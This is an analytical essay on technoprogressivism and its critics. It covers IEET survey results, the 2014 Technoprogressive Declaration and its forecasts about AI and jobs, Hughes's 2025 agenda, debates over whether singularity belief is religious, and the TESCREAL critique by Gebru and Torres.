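Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Reynolds (2008) reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the association's 2007 survey expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, who opposed transhumanism, concluded that many members were happily promoting something they thought would be disastrous. Some may have understood "cataclysmic" only as "very sudden". In the 2012 Terasem poll, 56.5% predicted accelerating progress followed by a singularity, but that question was worded more mildly and covered the next 50 to 100 years.

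More than 400 people answered the 2013 IEET survey, which covered both belief and allegiance. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) reports that only 52% of supporters of singularitarianism expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of other respondents. Nearly half of the supporters therefore had something slower, later or less violent in mind.

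The same survey shows how much the two movements overlapped. About half of the respondents called themselves technoprogressive, and 63% of those supported singularitarianism. Support was higher among radical leftists (58%) than among other respondents (45%), which Hughes attributed to the revolutionary left's old attraction to a sudden break with the past. The technoprogressive label also appealed to some people it was meant to exclude, since 14% of those who used it also chose a right-wing libertarian label. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) reported that the share of technoprogressives had risen to 54%. But both surveys reached IEET's own audience, and 91% of the technoprogressives in the first survey were men.

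### Paris, November 2014

Technoprog, the French transhumanist association, organised the Transvision conference in Paris in November 2014. It invited open opponents of transhumanism to speak, and the event attracted national media attention. Twyman (2014) recalled in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF* that participants worked out the declaration at a meeting on Friday night. Members of Technoprog took part, along with Hughes, Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism and David Wood of the London Futurists. Wood also founded Transpolitica, which published a defence of the singularitarian stance, so not all the drafters were hostile to singularitarians.

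Carrico had warned against this kind of document in *Technorealism and Technoprogressivism* (2005), where he distrusted movements with "founding documents" for members to sign. He wanted "technoprogressive" to describe a loose family of campaigns and ideas. He had never considered himself a transhumanist, and by 2009, in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult*, he was mocking Hughes's democratic version of transhumanism as a "presumably more progressive Robot Cult".

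### What the declaration asks for

*Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014), published on 22 November, is less than 500 words long. It calls the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and argues that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from their limitations. It seeks to work with organisations of workers and the unemployed, and with campaigns for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities, and digital freedom. It connects these causes to enhancement because most of them involve control over one's own body or mind.

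The declaration called on governments to spend far more on anti-ageing research and to give everyone access to the resulting therapies. It also rejected any distinction between therapy and enhancement. That distinction matters in practice because regulators generally approve drugs for specific diseases and insurers generally pay for treatment, so a drug that slowed ageing in healthy people would fit neither system well. The declaration also called for reforms to speed up the approval of drugs and devices, which is a standard libertarian demand too.

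The Technoprogressive Declaration predicted that AI, robotics and other technologies would "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create" while people also lived longer. It called for a radical reform of the economy to guarantee every human being an income, health care and lifelong access to education. The goal was to free people from having to work at all. The declaration did not suggest an amount for the income or explain who would pay for these guarantees.

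The 2014 declaration has only one sentence on expanding rights to "all persons, human or not". Hughes would include great apes and self-aware machines, but the sentence does not specify which beings are persons or which rights they should have, so someone who believes that no machine will ever qualify could still sign the declaration.

Finally, the declaration proposed that technoprogressives join movements working to reduce existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Technoprogressives would warn these movements about new threats they did not yet take seriously, and look for technologies that could reduce the danger. The declaration also said that countries would have to cooperate. It named no particular threat and mentioned AI only in connection with jobs.

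### What technoprogressives take from singularitarians

The declaration does not use the word "singularity", but Hughes had explained a year earlier how technoprogressive thought relates to singularitarianism. Unlike most policy experts in 2013, he accepted that AI and brain science may advance very rapidly and that people should prepare for this. He rejected the idea that building a friendly superintelligence is the only way to protect humanity from a hostile one. He also thought that people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff because it resembled religious prophecy. He considered a gradual accumulation of social effects far more likely, and easier for democracies to control.

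IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* had made a more modest case for political work. It argued that nobody can know which technology will change everything, so the most useful thing to do is improve the institutions that will have to deal with it. This is good advice if the change is slow enough for institutions to respond. Hughes's explanation of why people believe in a sudden takeoff is not evidence that takeoff will be slow. Progress up to December 2026 has been gradual enough to fit his view, but his view, like Hanson's, has the problem that AI has not yet completely taken over AI research.

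Hughes also saw that democratic control would be harder than the slogan makes it sound. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts to control weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked whether they wanted off-switches on the internet, which might stop a dangerous AI but would help governments censor their citizens. The declaration's call for international cooperation does not answer either question.

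### Has AI destroyed more jobs than it created?

There has been no lasting rise in unemployment so far, at least in the United States. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), compared with 5.8% in the month of the Paris conference. Hiring had stalled, and the small loss of jobs may be an early sign of trouble, but one month's figure is weak evidence.

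Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The construction gain exceeds the layoffs by about 111,000 jobs, but this difference does not measure AI's full effect on employment. The layoff count misses people whom companies never hired because software could do the work, and it includes cuts that managers might have made anyway. The construction jobs will also disappear if companies stop building data centres.

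The forecast has therefore not come true in the twelve years since 2014, though the drafters set no deadline and AI agents have only recently become able to do long tasks by themselves. IEET insists in *Technoprogressive Ideology* that "this time is different", but people have said the same about earlier waves of automation, so anyone who still believes the forecast has reason to be cautious. Hughes still expected technological unemployment, but he admitted to Vilaça and colleagues that believers in it had been "wrong quite often". He gave the example of the falling share of Americans in paid work after 2000, which came mostly or entirely from the ageing of the population.

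The case for a basic income does not depend on this forecast. Carrico's main argument was that workers who can afford to leave a bad job can bargain with their employers and report abuses without fear. Hughes argues that universal programmes survive better than programmes for the poor because everyone has a reason to defend them. In the United States, politicians find it much easier to cut Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, than Medicare, which covers nearly everyone over 65. Hughes suggested that even a payment of one dollar a month would be useful, because the government could increase it quickly in a crisis.

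A basic income that people could live on would be difficult to pay for. Hughes roughly estimated that dividing all American social spending equally would give each person about $5,000 a year. That would also abolish the existing programmes, which is why some libertarians like the idea. Hughes wants a basic income in addition to hospitals, universities and other public services, which would require much higher taxes. He had predicted, in an article that Vilaça quoted to him, that any left-right coalition for a basic income would probably break up once this became clear.

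### The libertarian objection

Libertarians argue that regulation delays benefits. If a therapy would save 100,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would lead to half a million deaths, and a regulator will get less blame for those than for approving a harmful drug. Ronald Bailey added a political objection in *Trans-Human Expressway*, his 2005 review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason. He thought Hughes had effectively rebutted the left's hostility to technology but was "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Majorities can forbid things that harm nobody else, and many voters would like to forbid human enhancement.

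Hughes had replied to similar arguments before Bailey made his. He thought frightened voters would demand bans if the only alternative was an unregulated market, so credible safety rules would bring new technologies into use sooner. He also argued that only governments can guard against the worst accidents, since no insurance policy could compensate anyone for the destruction of the biosphere. Even Max More, the founder of extropianism, had come to accept some preventive government action. These are good arguments for having regulation, but they don't show how much is needed.

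Hughes also replied, less convincingly, that libertarian transhumanists are inconsistent, because they often praise the market as an order that evolved without a planner but want to replace evolution with design. But Friedrich Hayek, the economist behind the idea, valued markets because they use information that no planner has, and someone can believe that and still want to redesign the human body.

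Bailey's complaint about majorities is partly right. Bodily self-determination is not secure if voters can abolish it, so technoprogressives need rights that limit democracy as well as institutions that extend it. They accept this in principle, since Hughes includes strong protection for civil liberties and minorities in his definition of democracy. But they still have to say which decisions should be left to individuals and which should be put to voters.

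Carrico's "proportionate precautionary principle" offers a partial answer. The more serious the possible harm, according to the relevant science, the more justification people must provide before imposing the risk on others. People who would leave an existing harm in place must meet the same burden. A drug that endangers only the adult who chooses to take it would need relatively little justification, whereas a machine that could copy itself uncontrollably would need a great deal. The principle works less well when scientists disagree about the size of the risk, as they do about superintelligence.

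### The objection from the left

Many people on the left suspect that talk of radical technology distracts from redistribution. Carrico himself gave them some evidence when he observed that people have probably had the technical means to end poverty and illiteracy since the eighteenth century. If politics has been the obstacle since then, better technology will not remove it.

Technoprogressives reply that they want redistribution as well. Carrico's programme consisted of a basic income, universal health care and a democratic world government, and he warned that it would disappoint readers who wanted immortality and robot armies. Hughes argued that the left confuses technologies with the companies that control them, and that because the technologies will probably arrive anyway, refusing to deal with them leaves the decisions to those companies. He also thought that technology could remove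 some causes of inequality. Artificial wombs, for example, would free women from the burdens of pregnancy. He found a politics that only resists things "boring and depressing" and unlikely to inspire anyone.

These answers defend the theory better than they defend the movement. When IEET surveyed its audience in 2013, anti-ageing work was the most popular of its activities, as a left-wing critic would have predicted. The objection is weakest on AI, because who owns the most capable systems and who receives the income they produce are questions about redistribution.

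### The 2025 agenda

After the American election of November 2024, Hughes returned to these questions with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. He outlined their ideas in IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which he offered as a starting point for discussion. The paper combines social democracy with the view that new technologies are already urgent political issues, and adds enthusiasm for large public projects, which he took from the "abundance" wing of the Democratic Party. Members of that wing argue that voters lose faith in democracy when governments regulate but cannot build. One of their main examples is California's failure to complete its high-speed railway.

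The 2025 agenda is more cautious than the declaration about work and more specific about AI:

| Subject | 2014 declaration | 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Work and income | A guaranteed income and freedom from the need to work | A small but growing basic income, with retraining, public jobs and stronger labour rights |
| AI | Mentioned only as a cause of job losses | Regulation like the European Union's, plus trials of public ownership or utility status for the most powerful models |
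| Corporate power | Not mentioned | Antitrust action to break up monopolies, and progressive taxation |
| Public building | Not mentioned | Housing, high-speed rail and clean energy |
| Longevity | More public research and universal access | Much the same, with universal health insurance in the United States |

A public utility, such as water or electricity, must be available to everyone on fair terms, usually at prices that a regulator controls. Hughes argued that billions of people had contributed the work on which language models depend, so the public deserves a say in how the models operate and a share of the profits. The argument has force, but any national scheme would leave out contributors in other countries. An American public utility, for example, would not give most contributors a say or a share of the profits.

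Public ownership would also not solve the singularitarians' technical problem of how to control a superintelligence. Hughes cited AI risk as one reason for stronger international institutions, but he did not say whether governments should allow anyone to build a superintelligence. He also listed artificial general intelligence among the "moonshot" opportunities for public investment, alongside reversing ageing and exploring space. Yudkowsky, who wants development halted worldwide, would regard a publicly funded project as another competitor in the race.

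### How much influence did the movement have?

The declaration had very little direct influence. According to IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015), seven organisations and 56 individuals had signed it within two months of the conference. Nearly all of the organisations were transhumanist or futurist groups. No trade union, disability organisation or reproductive-rights group was on the list, although the drafters had named those movements as the allies they wanted. Hughes later counted dozens of groups and hundreds of individuals, but he described the groups as futurist too.

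Lack of money was part of the problem. Hughes wrote in 2016 that IEET had an agenda suited to a budget of several million dollars but was getting by on a few tens of thousands a year. He admitted that by trying to do too much, "we did everything a little less well." Yudkowsky's institute also started small, but it attracted wealthy donors and had connections to the founders of AI companies. IEET never had comparable backers, and a programme of higher taxes and antitrust action was unlikely to appeal to technology investors.

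Hughes could point to several ideas that had become much more respectable since IEET began, including basic income, anti-ageing research and concern about existential risk. He claimed only that IEET had taken part in these changes, and even that is hard to test. Thomas Paine proposed something like a basic income in the 1790s, and Hughes thought the idea's recent popularity owed much to the payments governments made during the Covid pandemic and to anxiety about AI. The mainstream social democratic parties he most wanted to persuade had mostly not adopted it. Bostrom, IEET's other founder, helped put AI risk on the international agenda, but mainly through his own institute at Oxford and his writing on superintelligence.

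The movement had more success among transhumanists. It gave those on the left an organisation, a name and a journal, and made transhumanism harder to treat as a branch of libertarianism. By 2026 many politicians were arguing about who should profit from AI and what to do for people who lose their jobs to it, but most of them probably came to these questions without help from technoprogressives.

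## The charge that the singularity is a religious hope

Technoprogressives also took part in a long argument over whether belief in the singularity is religion in disguise. Critics have used this charge to explain why people believe, to argue that the forecast is false, and to criticize the belief's effect on politics. They often treat these as one claim, although each needs different evidence.

### From a joke to an accusation

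The best-known version of the charge comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture God will lift believers to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In the novel the nerds turn out to be right and live on as conscious programs, though critics often quote the line as MacLeod's own verdict. According to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, some enthusiasts themselves spoke of a "techno-rapture" and expected it around 2035.

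The science journalist John Horgan turned the joke into an accusation in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), written for a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the longing for transcendence understandable, but thought engineers and scientists should work on problems such as poverty, nuclear proliferation and climate change.

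Horgan's factual argument was that neuroscientists had not deciphered the neural code, the rules by which nerve signals carry thoughts. He also suspected that each mind is too individual to transfer to another medium. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* sets out this reasoning but rejects his conclusion. Horgan's argument works best against uploading, the hope of copying a human mind into a computer. It has little force against AI that engineers train without copying a brain. The complaint about escapism doesn't bear on the forecast either, since superintelligence could arrive even if everyone who expects it neglects the climate.

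*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither empirical evidence nor a sound rational argument supports the singularity, and that its believers are therefore fideists, people who rely on faith instead of reason. This charge does not depend on any resemblance to Christianity, and good evidence would refute it. It was already too strong in 2011, because Chalmers had published his step-by-step argument for the singularity the year before. Someone who accepts his premises for the reasons he gives is not relying on faith, even if other readers reject them. Progress in AI since 2011 has also supplied some of the missing empirical evidence, at least for the claim that machines can match people at difficult intellectual work.

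### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about AI, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil.

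*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws parallels between apocalyptic religion and the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil. They complain that human bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect people to escape by uploading themselves into machines and living in a virtual world, and they hope to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Ancient apocalyptic writers thought God had fixed the course of history in advance, and Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution and technical progress much the same role.

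The comparison is persuasive for these two authors, but not for everyone who expects superintelligence. Geraci himself notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on uploading, resurrection or a dislike of the body.

Geraci also claimed that the religious background of Western culture causes belief in uploading and transcendent machines. He supported this claim by comparing the West with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Robots there could take part in religious life without anyone promising that they would save humanity. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci acknowledged that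 the comparison needed much more data.

In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) considered a possible motive, based on a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. They had proposed that people invented gods because no human being could give them immortality or perfect health. If so, people who stop trusting gods might look to science for the same things. Geraci admitted that nobody can prove this theory and that it "may be wildly inaccurate". It at least fits Bainbridge well, since he expected science to displace religion and helped found a group that wanted to make uploading possible.

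Geraci did not intend any of this as a refutation. In 2010 he set aside whether the predictions were accurate, and in 2024 he wrote that he was "not taking sides". Some critics who cite the resemblance have been less careful to distinguish it from a refutation.

The charge also depends on how broadly people define religion. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) argue that transhumanism is a religion, adapting the American philosopher William James's account, which focused on personal experiences of the divine. Broad definitions can help scholars notice what a movement does for its members. But as Geraci mentions, scholars have also found hidden religion in professional sport and the branding of Coca-Cola. If the word covers all of these, calling a movement religious is no longer much of a criticism.

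### Hughes's types of millennialism

Hughes compared singularitarians with a wider range of movements in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His subject was millennialism, the expectation of an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually into a perfected one. He borrowed three categories from Christian theology and applied them to secular politics as well:

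| Type | What believers expect | Religious example | Secular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | Things will get much worse before a power beyond human control puts them right | The Millerites, who found a timetable for the Second Coming in the Bible | Classical Marxism, in which capitalism brings about its own overthrow |
| Amillennialism | The transformation is already under way in some existing institution | The early Catholic Church's view of itself | Foreign admirers of Stalin's or Mao's government |
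| Post-millennialism | People must first build the better world themselves | Christian campaigns against slavery and alcohol | Leninism, which needs a revolutionary party |

A movement becomes messianic when its followers think a particular leader or group has a unique role. Hughes also distinguished utopian movements, which expect a wonderful outcome, from apocalyptic ones, which expect a catastrophe.

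Kurzweil resembles the premillennialists in one respect, since he thinks technical progress continues through wars and depressions whatever people do. Unlike them, he does not expect a period of disaster first. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he made fun of the comparison by including a picture of himself as a street prophet with a sign. Moravec's version has something closer to damnation. He wrote that an entity which fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the usual fate of people who stay too long on Earth.

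Hughes later placed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in the messianic category. In his view, its researchers lived rather like monks and were trying to build a god that would protect humanity from hostile machines. He considered this magical thinking. The messianic label fits the institute's early hope of creating the first superintelligence itself. Calling its thinking magical is less fair, because Yudkowsky thought that building a safe machine was an extremely hard technical problem that good intentions would not solve.

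From this history Hughes derived four biases: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism and messianism. He wrote that he was not judging the forecasts. Great pessimism was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and individuals sometimes do change history. People can therefore use his list to look for these errors in their own thinking, but not to establish that they have made one. In the next chapter of the same book, Yudkowsky drew on psychological experiments to recommend similar self-examination.

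Hughes's main concern was political. If technology will bring the singularity regardless of what anyone does, collective action is unnecessary. If governments are also too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe, only a few programmers can make a difference. Hughes thought this explained why the idea appealed to libertarians, who already distrusted government. The explanation is plausible for the movement's donors and organisers, but his 2013 survey found support among radical leftists, which counts against it.

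### Carrico's critique of "superlative" technology

Carrico's attack was more hostile, though IEET published it while he was one of its fellows. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, began with the attributes that theologians give to God. These are hard to reconcile. A God who already knows everything that will happen seems unable to do anything else, and a God who is both perfectly good and all-powerful would presumably prevent suffering. Carrico argued that futurists had turned these impossible attributes into promises that sound technical. He matched each promise with a practical goal that he thought it displaced:

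| Attribute of God | Futurist promise | Practical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience (knowing everything) | Superintelligence | Well-founded knowledge |
| Omnipotence (unlimited power) | Superlongevity, or vastly longer life | Health care based on informed consent |
| Omnibenevolence (perfect goodness) | Superabundance, or the end of scarcity | A commonwealth whose benefits people share |

In Carrico's account, each promise takes its emotional force from the first column and its meaning from the third. "Superlongevity", for example, makes sense only because people already know what it means for medicine to keep someone alive. But people who concentrate on the promise start to see a long life as a personal reward that technology will deliver, and neglect the arguments about who pays for treatment, who gets it and who may refuse it. Carrico wanted to keep attention on those arguments because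 "we will never transcend our need of one another".

The theological comparison is the weakest part of Carrico's argument. A superintelligence would not have to know everything, so the paradoxes of omniscience do not apply to it, and a person who lived for a thousand years would not be omnipotent. Carrico acknowledged that no technology could literally provide divine attributes. He claimed that the desire for them drives enthusiasm for these technologies, but he did not offer the interviews or surveys needed to test that claim.

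His point about displacement is better and does not depend on theology. A movement with limited time and money can spend too much of both on a distant prospect. But it does not have to, since the Technoprogressive Declaration combined longevity research with universal access.

Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, later focused on inevitability. He argued that there is no technology in general, only particular technologies, some speeding up while others stall. People who talk about "technology" advancing, he said, conceal who controls it and who benefits. His example was automation, which was supposed to bring general prosperity and more leisure. Without strong unions or progressive taxes, he wrote, the gains went mostly to the rich.

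In the same essay, Carrico wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI "any time soon" than a growing pile of sand was. He was right that faster chips are not enough by themselves, but AI has since advanced much further than this dismissal suggested it could. His political argument would have been stronger without the dismissal, because who controls a technology matters more when the technology works.

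### The replies

Singularitarians answer that they expect a natural event with human causes. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the singularity "the opposite of religion" because its supporters trust human skill and science, not supernatural powers. Hughes quoted a longer defence that someone had added to Wikipedia, according to which the outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, insiders get no special privileges, unbelievers face no punishment, and the belief is based on evidence. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way. Yudkowsky said no, and added that humanity should just say "Oops" and treat religion as a mistake.

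These replies work for only some singularitarians. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI argument depends on the outcome being uncertain, but Kurzweil presents progress as practically unstoppable and has called the escape from biological limits "an essentially spiritual undertaking". The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomes the parallel with religion and thinks technology may help fulfil prophecy.

A more general reply is that a belief can resemble religion, or even descend from it, and still be true. The physicist Richard Jones conceded this in *Transhumanism has never been modern*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He traced transhumanist ideas back through British Marxists and Russian space enthusiasts to medieval prophecies of a coming age of perfection. But he also accepted that people dreamed of flying long before anyone could do it, and looked silly until it happened. He therefore asked for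 evidence from existing technologies. One reader pointed out that science and almost every secular philosophy also have religious predecessors.

The origin of a belief does affect how much to trust the believer. Hughes cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict an electronic escape from death expect it within their own lifetimes. Someone who badly wants to live forever may be too generous in judging the evidence that it will be possible. Kurzweil's poor forecasting record on medicine, on which his hopes of a long life depend, is consistent with this. This is a good reason to give his confidence less weight, but the evidence he cites has to be judged separately.

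Wishful thinking doesn't explain Yudkowsky's current view well, since he now expects the machine he once longed for to kill everyone. The religious comparison can still cover his case. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* treats Kurzweil as a prophet of the Rapture and Yudkowsky as someone who fears the day of judgment. But if both hope and dread count as signs of religion, the comparison fits almost any prediction of enormous change, so it can't help anyone decide which to believe.

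The resemblance does give one modest reason to doubt the prediction. Every dated prophecy of the end of the world has failed so far, so a person who knew nothing else about a new one should doubt it. That doubt should weaken when there is direct evidence to examine. In 1900, a warning that people would soon be able to destroy whole cities in seconds would have sounded like the Book of Revelation, but by 1945 it was true. Whether an intelligence explosion will happen depends on things like the returns to AI research, which we can't learn about from the history of religion.

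### Does the belief make people passive?

The political charge can be tested against what believers have done. Jones argued that people who think progress is inevitable have no reason to do the hard work it requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar claim about fear, which *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes. Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people had to focus on themselves and those they loved. But the survey measured agreement with a statement, not behavior, and it was not specifically about AI.

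Hughes had more direct evidence. In 2012 he was puzzled that most people who thought AI might destroy the world had done no more than give a few dollars to Friendly AI research. This was a reasonable description of the movement at the time.

Since 2023, people worried about superintelligence have organised open letters and protests and lobbied for new laws. The institute that Hughes called messianic has joined them. These campaigns refute the general claim that expecting superintelligence makes people politically passive. But the belief alone may not have been enough to move anyone, since much of the activity followed the release of ChatGPT, which made the danger seem closer.

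An example in Hughes's own chapter helps explain the change. In the late 1990s programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would fail on 1 January 2000. Some religious believers saw a sign of the end times, and some secular ones bought guns and generators. But governments and companies also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and the date passed without major disruption. Many analysts credited the repairs, though others still question whether all the spending was necessary. Fear led to action because people knew what caused the problem and how to fix it. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a Mormon transhumanist made a related point, reading dark prophecies as warnings meant to make people work to prevent what they foretell.

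Hughes's claim about inevitability is harder to assess, because the campaigners do not think superintelligence is inevitable. The claim applies to people who do, and they have not been passive either. Geraci reports that Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a 2003 law that funded nanotechnology research. Two years later Kurzweil joined the computer scientist Bill Joy in calling for international limits on the publication of dangerous virus genomes. Altman has described the technological future as unstoppable while running one of the companies building it.

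Belief in inevitability discourages restraint, as in Vinge's argument from competition. To answer that argument, critics need to show that countries could agree on limits and enforce them, because calling it a prophecy does not refute it.

Becker makes a different political charge, that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who promise salvation. Religion News Service reports that he applies this charge even to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The origins of DeepMind and OpenAI give him some support. But the charge is much less convincing against people who campaign for a worldwide halt, because a halt would destroy much of the AI companies' business.

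The objection to messianism has held up best. Hughes raised it against a small charity, but it now applies better to large companies whose leaders think their firm should be the first to build a superintelligence. The objection holds whether or not their motives are religious, and it is more serious if their forecast is right.

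## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

Since 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) largely because of a movement with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They call the movement TESCREAL, an acronym Torres coined. Gebru studies bias in AI systems and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Torres is a former member of the movement.

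The first three letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. The rest stand for:

- Cosmism, in the modern form that Goertzel set out in 2010. Cosmists hope that people will merge with machines, spread through space and redesign the universe itself.
- Rationalism, which here means the community around LessWrong, whose members try to train themselves to reason better.
- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. It supplies two letters.
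- Longtermism, the moral view that people should judge their actions mainly by the effects on the far future.

Torres wanted a single word for the seven ideologies because the same people kept appearing in several of them. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the ideologies to towns that have grown into each other until nobody can see the borders.

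### Why build an undefined machine?

Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry. AGI has no comparable specification. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and other companies use other definitions. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety. They then ask why so many researchers treat building one as an obvious goal. Their answer has four steps:

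1. The seven ideologies form one "bundle", because they share people, organisations and ideas.
2. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in it.
3. Its members expect AGI to bring about utopia, so they founded and funded companies to build it.
4. The resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability.

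Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

The opening argument about testing has held up fairly well. Companies now check general models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they cannot list everything that customers will ask a model to do. The argument also doesn't depend on the history that follows it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what makes a scientific goal well motivated, without tracing where anyone's ideas came from.

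### Did the movement start the race?

For the third step, the paper relies on biographies and funding. Goertzel, a cosmist who took part in the Extropian circle, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to create "transhuman AGI". In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru points to the movement's part in founding DeepMind and OpenAI, and then to Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which got much of its early money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Following the advice of effective altruists, he had set out to get rich and give the money away.

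These links are mostly documented, and they support the claim that the movement helped to start all three companies. They explain less about why the race continues. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls this "only part of the picture". The paper has no way to measure how much of the race is due to profit and how much to belief, and the companies have since needed far more money than believers alone could supply. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, also gives AGI as its goal, though it began well outside this Californian and Oxford network.

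The goal is older than the movement. In 1955, more than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores many strands of AI history that don't fit it. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the complaint about history. A better answer would be that McCarthy's generation already had the ambition, but the people in the bundle gave it urgency and found investors for it in the 2010s.

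### The eugenics argument

The second step, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters tried to improve the human population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Second-wave eugenicists hope to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Torres counts transhumanism as part of the second wave.

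Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The paper also offers evidence that old attitudes survived, much of which Globaia lists. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' email list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages and apologised for it in 2023, though Torres argues that he never withdrew the claim about race. His 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and so lower average intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change.

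This is serious evidence about some influential people and one important organisation. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that such attitudes are "widespread", because a collection of the worst quotations can't show how common the attitudes are. Context also matters for the passage on dysgenic pressures, in which Bostrom noted that IQ scores had been rising and thought that other developments would make the issue moot long before evolution had much effect.

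The word "eugenics" also covers very different practices. Much of the horror attached to it comes from the forced sterilisations that governments carried out in the twentieth century. Most modern transhumanists want individuals to make their own decisions about enhancement. Torres replies that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, and Carrico had the same worry about a single standard of enhancement. This is a good objection to some enhancement policies, but supporting it requires evidence about how parents, employers and insurers would behave, and Huxley's career is not evidence of that.

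An idea isn't false because it has bad or religious origins. Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers now use those methods to detect discrimination by algorithms, and Galton's politics doesn't make their results wrong. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to Christian and political writing of the early and middle twentieth century, so if origins could refute a position, they would refute the critics' position too.

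### Torres as a transhumanist

Torres once defended transhumanism on the website of IEET, the technoprogressive institute. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, argued that technology had not reliably made people better off, because hunter-gatherers had lived fairly healthy and equal lives and most of the problems technology solved had been caused by earlier technology. People now invent filters, for example, to remove pollutants that were not in their distant ancestors' water. Torres also pointed out that, by Bostrom's count, the number of ways civilisation could end had risen from about one to about 23 since the Second World War.

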